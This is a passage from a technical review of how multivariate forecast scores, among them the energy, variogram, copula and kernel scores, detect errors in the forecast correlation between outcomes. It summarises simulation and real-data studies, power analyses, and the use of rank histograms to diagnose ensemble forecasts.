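The variogram score of order 0.5 reacts very differently. The observed difference between the two quantities is always 0, and so is the difference in every member of the correct forecast, which therefore scores 0. Under the independent forecast the difference is normal with variance 2, and

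$$E|X_1-X_2|^{0.5}=\frac{\sqrt2\,\Gamma(3/4)}{\sqrt\pi}=0.978.$$

The score is the square of this, 0.96, if one counts the pair once.

Perfect correlation is rare in practice. The same calculation for other pairs of normal quantities gives these results:

| True correlation | Forecast correlation | Rise in expected energy score | Rise in expected variogram score (order 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.9% | 20% |
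| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.9% | 136% |
| 1 | 0 | 7.4% | from 0 to 0.96 |
| 1 | −1 | 22% | from 0 to 1.35 |

If a forecaster predicts zero correlation between two outcomes when the true correlation is 0.5, the energy score worsens by less than 1%. Shifting both forecast means by about 0.13 standard deviations worsens it by roughly the same amount.

### The first comparisons

Pinson and Tastu (2013) first measured this weakness and derived the 7.4% in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*. They use "discrimination ability" to mean how well a score gives clearly different values to forecasts of different quality. They simulated 1,000 observations of two normally distributed quantities and compared the energy score of the true distribution with that of forecasts with a wrong mean, variance or correlation.

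In their plots, errors in the mean changed the score about 50 times as much as errors in the variance. This overstates the difference, because the two kinds of error weren't comparable in size. The means were off by up to about 15 standard deviations, while the largest forecast variances were about eleven times the true one. The result for correlations doesn't have this problem, because they tested the whole range from 0 to 1.

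Pinson and Tastu present 7.4% as an upper bound on the loss for two normal quantities with correct means and variances. The last row of the table shows that this holds only if the forecast doesn't get the sign of the correlation wrong. When more than two perfectly correlated quantities are forecast as independent, the loss grows with their number but levels off just under 15%.

They also found that the energy score penalises overestimating the correlation more than underestimating it. If the true correlation is 0.4, forecasting 0.8 worsens the score by 1.0%, while forecasting 0 worsens it by 0.5%. A forecaster who suspects some correlation but can't estimate it well therefore has little reason to stop assuming independence.

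Sampling noise can hide differences this small. In a wind power problem with 645 outcomes and a year of hourly forecasts, Pinson and Tastu needed more than 12 hours on eight processor cores to compute the average energy score with only 10 scenarios per forecast. Computers are faster now, but a score computed from few scenarios is still noisy.

In *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, Scheuerer and Hamill compared their variogram score with the energy and Dawid–Sebastiani scores. They simulated 5 or 15 outcomes from normal and Poisson distributions and compared the average scores of forecasts with wrong means, variances or correlations. The variogram scores separated right from wrong correlations clearly better than the energy score did. With Poisson data, every score except the variogram score of order 0.5 sometimes ranked a wrong forecast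 above the true one. Scheuerer and Hamill reached the same conclusion about correlations using statistically corrected wind speed forecasts for five wind parks in Colorado.

### Why errors in the mean dominate

Langmore (2025), in *Moment Expansions of the Energy Distance*, derived how much each kind of error contributes when there are many outcomes. The *energy distance* is the expected energy score of a forecast minus that of the true distribution:

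$$\mathcal D^2=E\lVert X-Y\rVert-\tfrac12E\lVert X-X'\rVert-\tfrac12E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert ,$$

where $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the truth. In the opening example it is 0.059.

Suppose the forecast and the truth are both normal and close to each other, and the $d$ outcomes have variances near $\lambda^2$ and only weak correlations. Let $\mu$ be the error in the means and $\Delta$ the error in the covariance matrix. Then for large $d$, leaving out a term that is negligible when $\mu$ is small,

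$$\mathcal D^2\approx\frac1{\sqrt{8d}}\left[\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lambda}+\frac{2\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2+(\operatorname{tr}\Delta)^2}{8d\lambda^3}\right].$$

$\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta$, and $\operatorname{tr}\Delta$ is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the errors in the variances.

The formula is easier to read with errors of a uniform size. Let every mean be off by $m$ standard deviations and every variance by a fraction $v$. Let every outcome's correlation with its $M$ nearest neighbours on each side be off by $r$. If one divides by the expected score of the true distribution, about $\lambda\sqrt{d/2}$, the relative increase is approximately

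$$\frac12\left[m^2+\frac{v^2}{8}+\frac{M r^2}{2d}\right].$$

With 100 outcomes, one neighbour on each side and errors of 0.1 throughout, the wrong means raise the score by 0.5%, the wrong variances by 0.06% and the wrong correlations by 0.0025%. The correlations contribute 1/25 as much as the variances, and would contribute 1/2,500 as much with 10,000 outcomes.

Errors in the means matter most because they affect only the first term of $\mathcal D^2$. The means drop out of $X-X'$ and $Y-Y'$, so those terms don't offset the error. A variance error changes those terms too, which cancels most of its effect.

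The factor $1/d$ for short-range correlations comes from averaging. The distance between two vectors is the square root of a sum of $d$ squared differences. If $d$ is large and each outcome is correlated with only a few others, this sum stays close to its expected value, which depends only on the marginals. The correlations affect how much the sum fluctuates around that value, but this fluctuation has only a small effect on the mean distance.

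Long-range correlations are an exception. If the correlations between all pairs of outcomes are off by $r$, the last term in the bracket becomes about $r^2/4$ and no longer shrinks as $d$ grows. An error of 0.1 in every correlation raises the score by about 0.125%, twice as much as the same relative error in every variance.

This also matters for training, because developers of machine-learning weather models have used the energy score as a loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Langmore asked how well training on the energy score corrects the covariance matrix. He compared the score's gradient, the direction of fastest change, with the gradient of an ideal loss that weights all errors in the covariance matrix equally. He measured how closely the two gradients align by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right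 angles.

A model might forecast 10,000 outcomes with variances that are all too large. If each outcome's covariances with about 100 others are also wrong, by about as much as its variance, the cosine is 0.10. If all covariances are wrong by about half as much as the variances, the cosine is 0.03. In both cases the energy score mainly pushes the model to fix the variances.

Once the variance errors no longer share a sign, the cosine rises to 0.20 for the local errors and 0.71 for the global ones. A model trained this way should therefore learn its variances first and then long-range correlations, while errors in local correlations may persist for a long time.

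The derivation assumes that the forecast is already close to the truth and that the correlations are weak, either originally or after transforming the outcomes. In Langmore's numerical checks, the relationships also held when the data didn't strictly meet the assumptions about the distributions.

### Small percentages and significance tests

Ziel and Berk argue that a small percentage change doesn't make the energy score a weak test. A percentage depends on the baseline. Adding 100 to every energy score would shrink the 7.4% in the opening example to 0.06%, but the evidence against the wrong forecast would be the same. For the variogram score, the baseline in that example is zero, so the percentage is undefined.

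Ziel and Berk therefore use the *Diebold–Mariano test*, which compares the average difference between two forecasters' scores with its own sampling error. For $N$ independent cases the statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta/\sqrt N},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the mean of the score differences and $s_\Delta$ their standard deviation. A value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

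The opening example supports their argument. The score difference there has a mean of 0.059 and a standard deviation of only 0.017. The correct forecast gets the better energy score unless $Z$ is more than four standard deviations from zero, which happens about once in 16,000 cases. With exact scores, a handful of observations would settle the matter, despite the gap of only 7.4%. (An ensemble adds sampling noise, so in practice it would take more.)

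For less extreme errors, Ziel and Berk repeated the simulation of Pinson and Tastu with 512 observations and 16,384 ensemble members and included negative correlations. They confirmed the small percentages. If the true correlation is −0.8 and the forecast is 0.3, for example, the energy score rises by 5%, the variogram score of order 1 by about 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. The test statistics were much closer together. With truly independent quantities, these forecast correlations were enough for a statistic of about 4:

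| Score | Negative forecast correlation | Positive forecast correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Sebastiani | −0.4 or below | 0.4 or above |
| Energy | −0.5 or below | 0.4 or above |
| Variogram, order 1 | −0.5 or below | 0.6 or above |

So the energy score was almost as good as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which has an advantage on normal data, and somewhat better than the variogram score. (The variogram score did better when the true correlation was high.)

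In a second simulation, adapted from Scheuerer and Hamill, they made the errors comparable by choosing forecasts with equally bad log scores. The true correlation was 0.71, and forecasting zero correlation was as bad as shifting both means by 0.77 standard deviations or making both variances 2.6 times too large. With 256 observations, the average statistics ranged from about 3 to 8 for the energy score and from about 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The energy score was noticeably weaker but, unlike the variogram score, it detected every error, including the wrong correlations.

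In their third simulation, covariances don't fully describe the dependence. Someone showers once every morning, at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock, so the household's electricity use peaks in exactly one of those hours. One wrong forecast gives each hour the right marginal distribution but lets the peaks occur independently, so some mornings have no shower and some have three. Another is a normal distribution with the correct means and covariances. The energy score distinguished the truth from these and five other wrong forecasts with only 32 observations, and its average statistics were between about 4 and 14. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each failed to distinguish some of the wrong forecasts from the truth.

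These results needed large ensembles. In a version with 16 observations, 16 members were far too few to detect most of the errors. For three of the wrong forecasts, the energy score's test statistic levelled off only at about 1,000 members, and for the two just described, even 16,384 may not have been enough. When Ziel and Berk raised the number of hours from three to nine, only the energy score still significantly distinguished the true forecast from the wrong ones, and only with the larger ensembles.

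Stock (2022), in *Investigations on the discrimination ability of multivariate scoring rules*, also rejected percentage changes as a sufficient measure. He used the same test and found that the energy score discriminated best overall among these three scores. In his simulations, it typically discriminated better with an exponent $\beta$ below the usual 1. Stock wrote this dissertation at the University of Siegen, which is also Berk's university, so their agreement isn't entirely independent.

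The energy score is still insensitive in small samples, even though the objection to percentages is correct. The test statistic grows with the square root of the number of observations, so a statistic of 4 with 512 observations corresponds to about 1 with 30, which isn't significant. By this estimate, an evaluator with a month of daily forecasts would usually miss an error of 0.4 in the correlation between two quantities.

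### Financial data

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, tested the scores in a more realistic setting than two normal quantities. They used daily data on eight exchange rates, eight US interest rates and eight commodity indices, with the longest series running from 1991 to 2018. They fitted eight forecasting models to each data set. Some assume that tomorrow resembles the recent past, while others, known as GARCH models, let volatility change from day to day.

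No one knows the true distribution of real market data, so Alexander and colleagues let the models take turns as the truth. At the start of each quarter they fitted all eight models, drew 5,000 possible outcomes for the next day from one of them, and scored all eight forecasts on each outcome. They then counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome. If the true model was a GARCH model with changing correlations, this error rate was:

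| Score | Error rate across the three data sets |
|---|---|
| Variogram, order 0.5 | 31–32% |
| Variogram, order 1 | 39–42% |
| Energy | 39–42% |
| Variogram, order 2 | 50–54% |

A proper score can have an error rate of 50% on single outcomes, no better than a coin toss, and still favour the true model on average, because a few very large values can dominate the average. At order 2, the variogram score squares the differences between outcomes and then squares the errors in those squared differences, so rare large market moves have a very large effect on the score. Even when averaged over 5,000 outcomes, the score sometimes ranked a wrong model first.

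The same experiment shows that relative changes can be misleading. Alexander and colleagues also computed the average ratio of all the models' scores to the true model's score. It was 1.23 for the energy score, and 2.79, 5.30 and 78.13 for the variogram scores of order 0.5, 1 and 2. By this measure the variogram score of order 2 looks by far the best, although it was the least reliable of the four.

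Overall, they recommend the variogram score of order 0.5. Their case against the energy score rests on its higher error rate as well as on percentages, so Ziel and Berk's objection doesn't fully answer it. However, most of the eight models differ in their marginals as well as their dependence, so the results show which score is best at telling whole models apart but can't show how much of that comes from the correlations.

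Comparing two of the GARCH models comes closer to isolating the dependence. Both treat the individual volatilities in the same way, but one keeps the correlations constant and the other lets them change. When the model with changing correlations was taken as the truth for the exchange rates, the constant-correlation model mostly came close behind it on all four scores. With only 100 outcomes instead of 5,000, there was often a risk that even the variogram score of order 0.5 would rank the wrong model higher.

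### How many observations it takes

Evaluators of machine-learning forecasts often have even fewer observations and far more outcomes. Marcotte and colleagues tested five scores in this setting (the log score, the CRPS, the energy score, the variogram score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score) on 19 kinds of error. Ten of the errors were in means or variances, one was in skewness, six were in correlations and two were in the number of peaks of the distribution.

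For each error they varied the number of outcomes $d$ and the number of forecast samples $m$. They simulated 1,000 differences between the score of the wrong forecast and that of the true distribution. From the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these differences one can calculate the statistical power with $n$ observations, at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

$$\text{power}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\mu}{\sigma}-1.645\right),$$

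where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Marcotte and colleagues call the combinations of $d$, $m$ and $n$ at which a score reaches a given power its *region of reliability*.

They set the size of each error so that the log score has a power of 0.8, mostly for $n=30$. The log score is the natural reference because no other test between two fully known distributions has more power. Using it also makes the benchmark hard, since the log score accumulates evidence from all outcomes. By a rough calculation, if 16 outcomes form eight correlated pairs and the forecast treats them as independent, the log score reaches a power of 0.8 at a correlation of about 0.3. With 1,024 outcomes in pairs, a correlation of about 0.04 is enough. Another score with low power therefore misses errors that the log score would detect, some of which are small.

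The next table gives the power for nine of the errors at the best sample size $m$, averaged over the numbers of outcomes.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| One variance too low | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| All variances too low | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Skewness missing | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
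| Correlation between all outcomes missing | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between all outcomes invented | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Correlation within pairs missing | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Correlation within pairs invented | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Extra peak in the joint distribution | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The CRPS's true power for wrong correlations is 0.05. It appears as 0.08 because that figure is the best result over several sample sizes, which favors lucky simulations. The energy score's power of 0.11 and 0.12 for correlations within pairs is therefore barely better than chance. The energy score did better when the missing correlation linked all outcomes, which fits Langmore's distinction between short-range and long-range errors.

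According to the power formula, a score with a power of 0.25 at 30 observations requires about 200 observations to reach a power of 0.8, and a score with a power of 0.11 at 30 observations requires more than 1,000.

The averages hide large differences between settings. With 30 observations, the scores had these regions of reliability:

- If all means were wrong, the CRPS and the energy score reached a power of 0.8 with up to 32 outcomes and at least 1,024 samples. With fewer samples than outcomes their power fell below 0.2, and they would have needed about 300 observations to match the log score. The variogram score stayed below 0.2 throughout.
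- If a positive correlation between the outcomes was missing, the Dawid–Sebastiani score reached 0.8 only with 32 outcomes and 16,384 samples. The energy score never reached 0.8. It got to 0.5 with 16 outcomes and at least 8,192 samples, and to 0.2 with up to 64 outcomes and at least 512 samples. The variogram score reached 0.2 with up to 128 outcomes, whatever the number of samples.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score has an advantage in the correlation tests because their simulated data are normally distributed. When the forecast had the wrong number of peaks, every score except the log score failed. Adding observations always helps. Adding samples usually helps too, but each score's power then approaches a limit that can be well below 1.

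The same scores detected wrong correlations much better in the experiment with solar plants, which had 9,864 outcomes, 100 samples and 30 observations. When Marcotte and colleagues removed all correlations across plants and times, the energy and variogram scores both had a power of 1.0, even though there were far more outcomes than samples. This error was much larger than those in the benchmark. Sunshine also affects many plants together, so the error was probably long-range, the kind the energy score reacts to most.

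Errors in the marginals gave the opposite result. With a small constant added to every value, the energy score had a power of only 0.19 and the variogram score 0.05. With every value multiplied by 1.05, both reached 0.75, and the CRPS reached 0.85. Only the log score reliably detected all three errors.

Marcotte and colleagues point out that the CRPS and the variogram score complement each other, because in most tests one did well where the other did badly. They also advise evaluators to look up the power for their own numbers of outcomes, samples and observations before they trust a comparison. Recent papers on time-series models mostly work where the power is low. They typically draw between 100 and 1,000 samples per forecast, and use these data sets:

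| Data set | Outcomes per forecast | Observations used for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 240 | 5 |
| Solar power | 3,288 | 7 |
| Electricity | 8,880 | 7 |
| Road traffic | 23,112 | 7 |
| Taxi rides | 29,136 | 57 |
| Wikipedia page views | 60,000 | 5 |

More observations are often available. The electricity data, for instance, cover 5,790 time points, so evaluators could test on many more than seven forecasts if they trained on less data.

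## Scores that separate dependence from the individual forecasts

The energy score is not very sensitive to wrong correlations, so it can fail to show a real improvement in the dependence. In *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026), a better copula clearly improved the joint log score but barely changed the energy score, while a change to the marginals alone changed the energy score several times as much. To assess the dependence, an evaluator can score the copula by itself, score a function of the outcomes such as their sum, or change how the energy score measures the distance between scenarios.

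### Scoring the copula

The *copula energy score* of Ziel and Berk replaces each value with its position in its marginal forecast distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, then computes the energy score of these positions. In the two-town example, each town's three forecast temperatures become 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The observed 2 and 3 °C each exceed two of the three members, so both become 2/3. The energy score of the positions is 0.18 for the matched forecast and 0.22 for the crossed one. Ziel and Berk also rescale the score and subtract a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. Because the positions have no units, air pressure can't dominate temperature in the score.

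Ziel and Berk multiply the copula score by the average CRPS so that the result also covers the marginals. They multiply rather than add because the CRPS has a unit and the copula score doesn't. In a sum, switching rainfall from millimetres to inches would change the weight given to dependence.

This product reacts more strongly than the energy score, but it isn't a better test. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast 0.3, the product rose by 12%, more than twice as much as the energy score. But the energy score did best on the Diebold–Mariano test, followed by the copula energy score and then the product. In the simulation with equally bad log scores, the product's average test statistics were about 2 to 5, clearly lower than the energy score's. This is probably because the CRPS adds noise to the product but no information about dependence.

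The copula energy score did much better on real data, monthly counts of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960. Ziel and Berk made 19 forecasts, each for 12 months, with a simple model that predicts each month from the previous 12. They also made two distorted versions, one in which the random errors of successive months moved in lockstep and one in which they moved in opposite directions.

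| | Original model | Lockstep errors | Opposite errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 28.28 | 28.32 | 28.29 |
| Energy score | 120.8 | 197.3 | 203.2 |
| Copula energy score | 0.114 | 0.304 | 0.312 |

The test statistics against the two distorted versions were 27 and 30 for the energy score, and 131 and 159 for the copula energy score. The forecast periods overlap, which probably inflates all four numbers.

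### When the marginals are wrong

The positions depend on the forecaster's own marginals, so the copula score can be badly misleading. Suppose a forecaster knows that two quantities are independent but makes both marginals far too wide. Every observation then falls near the middle of its forecast distribution, at a position of about 0.5. The middle is never far from any scenario, so the penalty is small. The expected copula energy score, where lower is better, approaches 0.122, compared with 0.261 for the true distribution. If the forecaster also wrongly claims that the two quantities always move together, the score falls further, to 0.118.

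According to *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* (2024), no score can compare copula forecasts on their own unless the marginals are given and fixed. To see why, suppose the temperatures in two towns vary independently around 0 °C in winter and independently around 20 °C in summer. A proper score for copulas alone would favour independence in each season, and therefore also over the whole year. But for a random day of the year, the correct forecast is that the towns are likely to be both warm or both cold.

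Ziel and Berk correct for errors in the marginals by ranking the observed positions across all $N$ test cases and replacing the position with rank $R$ by $(2R-1)/(2N)$. If a forecast is too wide and four observations have positions of 0.45, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.56, these positions become 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. This works if the marginals are wrong in the same way every time, but not if they are too wide in summer and too narrow in winter.

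*How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* recommends a two-step test. The first step compares the forecasts' marginals. The second compares their copula scores only if the marginals are equally good, so a significant difference in that step comes from the copula.

The problem disappears if all the forecasts being compared have the same marginals. Lakatos only rearranged calibrated values, so the gains of 5.45 to 7.97% in the variogram score at the German stations came from changes in the dependence. The shuffling test in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) uses the same principle.

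### Transforming the outcomes before scoring

Pic and colleagues describe a more general method. One chooses a transformation $T$, applies it to the observation and to every scenario, and scores the result:

$$S_T(F,y)=S\big(T(F),T(y)\big).$$

$T$ could be the total rainfall in a river basin, the highest of several water levels, or the share of sites above a threshold. If $S$ is proper, so is $S_T$, because when observations follow $G$, the transformed observations follow $T(G)$, and a forecast of $G$ is also transformed into $T(G)$. But two forecasts get the same score if $T$ turns them into the same distribution. Strict propriety is guaranteed only if $S$ is strictly proper and $T$ never gives two different vectors the same value.

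Weighted sums of proper scores are also proper. The average CRPS is such a sum, in which each term scores one outcome. The variogram score is another, in which each term is a squared error for $|x_i-x_j|^p$.

The two solar plants from the first section, which each deliver 1 unit with probability 0.8, show how a sum brings out the dependence. The same clouds cover both, but one forecaster assumes independence. The CRPS of the separate plants always ties, but the forecasts for the total differ:

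| Total production | Shared clouds (true) | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The CRPS of the total is the sum of two Brier scores, one for "the total is 0" and one for "the total is at most 1". The correct forecast gives both events a probability of 0.2, and the independent forecast gives them 0.04 and 0.36. If both plants deliver, the scores are $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$ for the correct forecast and $0.04^2+0.36^2=0.13$ for the independent forecast. If neither delivers, they are 1.28 and 1.33. The expected scores are therefore 0.32 and 0.37.

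With more outcomes the effect can be much larger, because small covariances add up. Suppose a forecaster assumes that 100 standard normal quantities are uncorrelated, when every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The total has a standard deviation of 33, but the forecast implies 10. This error raises the expected CRPS of the total by 17% and the expected energy score of the whole vector by only about 0.1%. If the scores were computed exactly, both would still have a power above 0.8 with 30 observations. But with ensembles of 100 members, a rough calculation gives a power of almost 0.9 for the total and about 0.1 for the energy score, because the sampling noise is much larger than the small difference in the energy score.

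Scoring only the total can also miss errors that matter. If two of three plants share clouds and a forecaster names the wrong two, the forecast for the total of all three is still correct. But the error would mislead a manager who can run only two plants about which two to choose. Scoring the total of each pair would expose it.

Averages over an area are also useful in weather forecasting. If a forecast places a storm slightly too far east, scoring each grid point separately penalises it twice, once where it predicted the storm and once where the storm hit. A blurred forecast can then score better than a more realistic one. Pic and colleagues avoid this *double penalty* by scoring the average over a patch of the map, but averaging also hides errors that cancel out within the patch.

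### Local patches

One can also compute the energy score separately for each patch, using all the values in it. This *patched energy score* comes from *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (2021), which used it to train neural networks. If the dependence is mostly local, distant pairs contribute mainly noise, and small patches leave them out.

Pic and colleagues tested this on simulated maps of 20 by 20 points, with 500 observations and 100 scenarios per forecast. All the forecasts had correct marginals, but some had correlations that faded too quickly or too slowly with distance, and others were too rough or too smooth. The ordinary energy score didn't significantly distinguish the true forecast from the ones with the wrong smoothness. The patched score detected all four errors at every patch size they tried. The variogram score was more sensitive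 than the patched score, and a score based on differences among four neighbouring points was more sensitive still.

All such local scores fail to detect errors in the dependence between distant places. Suppose ten towns in a row each have a 50% chance of rain. The first and last towns always have the same weather, and the towns are otherwise independent. A forecaster treats all ten as independent. Any group of up to nine neighbouring towns leaves out at least one end of the row, so the forecast is exactly right within each group and gets the same score as the true distribution, whatever weather is observed. But it gives a probability of 0.25 to rain in both end towns, when the correct value is 0.5.

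Adding a score for the whole vector fixes this. Adding the energy score of all ten towns, with any positive weight, makes the combined score strictly proper, because only the true distribution minimises the added part and no forecast can beat it on the patches. A small weight preserves the sensitivity to local errors. However, the long-range error raises the energy score of the ten towns by only 0.34%, so a forecast with this error could still beat one with slightly worse patches. Reporting the two parts separately would show when this happens.

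### Kernel scores

The energy and variogram scores belong to one family, the *kernel scores*. A *kernel* $\rho(x,x')$ measures how different two scenarios are, and the score is

$$S_\rho(P,y)=E\,\rho(X,y)-\tfrac12E\,\rho(X,X')-\tfrac12\rho(y,y).$$

$X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast $P$. With $\rho(x,x')=\lVert x-x'\rVert^\beta$ this is the energy score. As *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* shows, the variogram score is the case

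$$\rho(x,x')=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\big(|x_i-x_j|^p-|x'_i-x'_j|^p\big)^2 .$$

The kernel determines which errors count. Temperatures of (1, 2) and (11, 12) in the two towns are 14.1 apart under the energy score's kernel with $\beta=1$ but 0 apart under the variogram kernel, so the variogram score misses an equal shift in both towns. Pic and colleagues prove that every kernel score is a sum of squared errors for some list of transformed quantities, so choosing a kernel means choosing that list and the weight of each item.

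*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* proposes another kernel, $-(1+\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)^{-1/2}$, which is −1 for identical scenarios, −0.10 at a distance of 10 and −0.01 at a distance of 100. An outlier therefore can't dominate the average. The resulting score is strictly proper even for distributions without a finite mean.

A kernel can also focus the score on floods or other high-impact events. *Threshold-weighted* kernel scores transform every scenario and observation so that differences outside the region of interest shrink or vanish, and the scores remain proper. Averaging an ordinary score over only the days when floods occurred, by contrast, rewards forecasters who always predict floods.

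The study applied them to three-day rainfall forecasts for 245 weather stations in and around Switzerland. It combined the same corrected marginals with four copulas: independence between days, the order of the raw ensemble, perfect dependence, and a Gaussian copula. The raw ensemble was the fifth forecast compared. The table gives energy scores, unweighted in the first row and threshold-weighted in the others.

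| Focus of the score | Raw ensemble | Independent | Raw order | Perfect dependence | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 3.35 | 3.27 |
| At least 25 mm on all three days, version A | 0.102 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.113 |
| At least 25 mm on all three days, version B | 0.733 | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.686 | 0.681 |
| At least 75 mm in total | 0.674 | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.602 |

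Version A replaces every scenario outside the region with (25, 25, 25), while version B raises any daily rainfall below 25 mm to 25 mm. For example, (40, 10, 30) becomes (25, 25, 25) in version A and (40, 25, 30) in version B. The raw ensemble and perfect dependence have the two worst unweighted scores but the two best under version A. The differences under version A are about as large as the standard errors of 0.010 to 0.012, so the reversal is weak evidence about the copulas, but it does show how much a technical choice can change the ranking.

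### Who chooses the transformation

An evaluator who chooses the transformation after seeing the results can often choose which forecast wins. Propriety offers little protection, because it guarantees only that the true distribution does best, and in practice every competitor is flawed. The same conflict between scores arises in building forecasts. When Lakatos added terms to the optimisation to get the covariances right, the gains in the other scores could shrink.

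The usual reply is that the choice should follow from the decision the forecast is for, and in some cases the decision supplies the score itself. In the solar problem with a fine of $\lambda$, promising $s$ when the plants produce $T$ yields a profit of $s-\lambda\max(0,s-T)$. The *quantile score*, a proper score for a forecast $s$ of the quantile at level $\alpha$, is

$$\mathrm{QS}_\alpha(s,T)=\max(0,s-T)-\alpha(s-T).$$

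With $\alpha=1/\lambda$, multiplying this by $\lambda$ gives $T$ minus the profit. $T$ does not depend on the forecast, so ranking forecasters by the money they would have earned is the same as ranking them by a proper score of the total.

Such a score penalizes a forecast error only if the error changes the decision. With two plants under the same clouds and a fine of 10, every forecast that puts the chance of zero production above 10% leads to promising nothing, so a forecast of 11% scores the same as the correct 20%. With a fine of 6, the same error would change the promise and cost money.

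The decision that a forecast supports often narrows the choice of weights without settling it. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) suggests weighting the variogram score according to whether an application depends on short or long time lags. It also notes that wrong dependence over time matters if users need to know whether and for how long a value will exceed a threshold, but not if they need only a separate interval for each time step. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* leaves the choice of weights to experts in the relevant field. Fixing the weights before the scores are known would prevent anyone from choosing them to make a particular system win.

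A forecast for the general public informs many different decisions, so no single decision can determine which score to use. Ziel and Berk recommend the energy score of the whole vector as the main measure, supplemented by the CRPS and by copula energy scores for pairs of outcomes. They also warn against relying on a score that isn't strictly proper. In their airline example, some of the forecasts with lockstep or opposite errors got significantly better variogram scores than the original 12-month model, even though the paths simulated from those forecasts looked clearly implausible.

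## Rank histograms for forecasts of many quantities

A proper score shows which of two forecasters did better, but not what either got wrong. Weather services look for such errors with *rank histograms*, which graph where the observations fell among the ensemble members. The shape of the graph often shows whether the forecasts were too high, too narrow or too wide. With one extra step, the same kind of graph can show whether the forecast dependence was too weak or too strong.

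### One quantity

Suppose a temperature forecast for one town has four members. The observation's rank among them runs from 1 (colder than every member) to 5 (warmer than every member). If the members and the observation are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, all five ranks are equally likely. Over many nights, each rank should come up about 20% of the time, so the histogram of ranks should be flat.

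Three departures from flatness are common:

- A U-shape means that the observation lands at the edge of the ensemble or outside it too often, usually because the ensemble is too narrow. If a large, normally distributed ensemble has half the correct standard deviation, the outer two tenths of the histogram contain 52% of the observations instead of 20%.
- A dome means that the ensemble is too wide. With twice the correct standard deviation, the outer two tenths contain only 1%.
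- A slope means bias. If the forecasts are too cold, the observation has a high rank too often.

For a forecast with a continuous distribution function $F$, $F(y)$, called the *probability integral transform*, replaces the rank. Its histogram has the same interpretation.

### Flat histograms from wrong forecasts

A forecaster can be wrong every day and still produce a flat histogram. The meteorologist T. M. Hamill gave the best-known example in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001). Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated a version of it. Each day has a number $\mu$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, which stands for everything one could know about the current state of the atmosphere. The outcome then comes from $N(\mu,1)$, a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1.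 The first four forecasters in this table are theirs:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $N(\mu,1)$ | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | $N(\mu+0.5,\,1)$, $N(\mu-0.5,\,1)$ or $N(\mu,\,1.69)$, at random | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of $N(\mu,1)$ and a copy shifted up or down by 1, at random | 0.63 |
| Climatological | $N(0,2)$ every day | 0.80 |
| Overreacting | $N(2\mu,2)$ | 0.80 |

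All five have a histogram that is flat or very nearly flat. Hamill's forecaster hands the job each day to one of three students. One always forecasts too high and one too low, so their histograms slope in opposite directions and average to a shallow U, 12% too low in the middle. The third student's forecasts are too wide, which produces a dome 30% too high in the middle. Averaged over all three students, the height in the middle is $(2\times0.88+1.30)/3=1.02$, where 1 is perfectly flat. In a histogram with ten bars, every bar would contain between 9.7% and 10.2% of the observations. By a rough calculation, a chi-squared test would need almost 50,000 independent cases for an 80% chance of detecting the departure from flatness.

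The overreacting forecaster doubles every departure from normal, so its ensemble members vary too much from one day to another. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, consider this flaw plausible in operational weather forecasts. On a day with $\mu=2$ the forecast centres on 4, so the observation usually falls among the coolest members, and on cold days it usually falls among the warmest. Over the year these opposite errors cancel exactly in the rank histogram. The forecast has the same expected CRPS as one that ignores the current weather.

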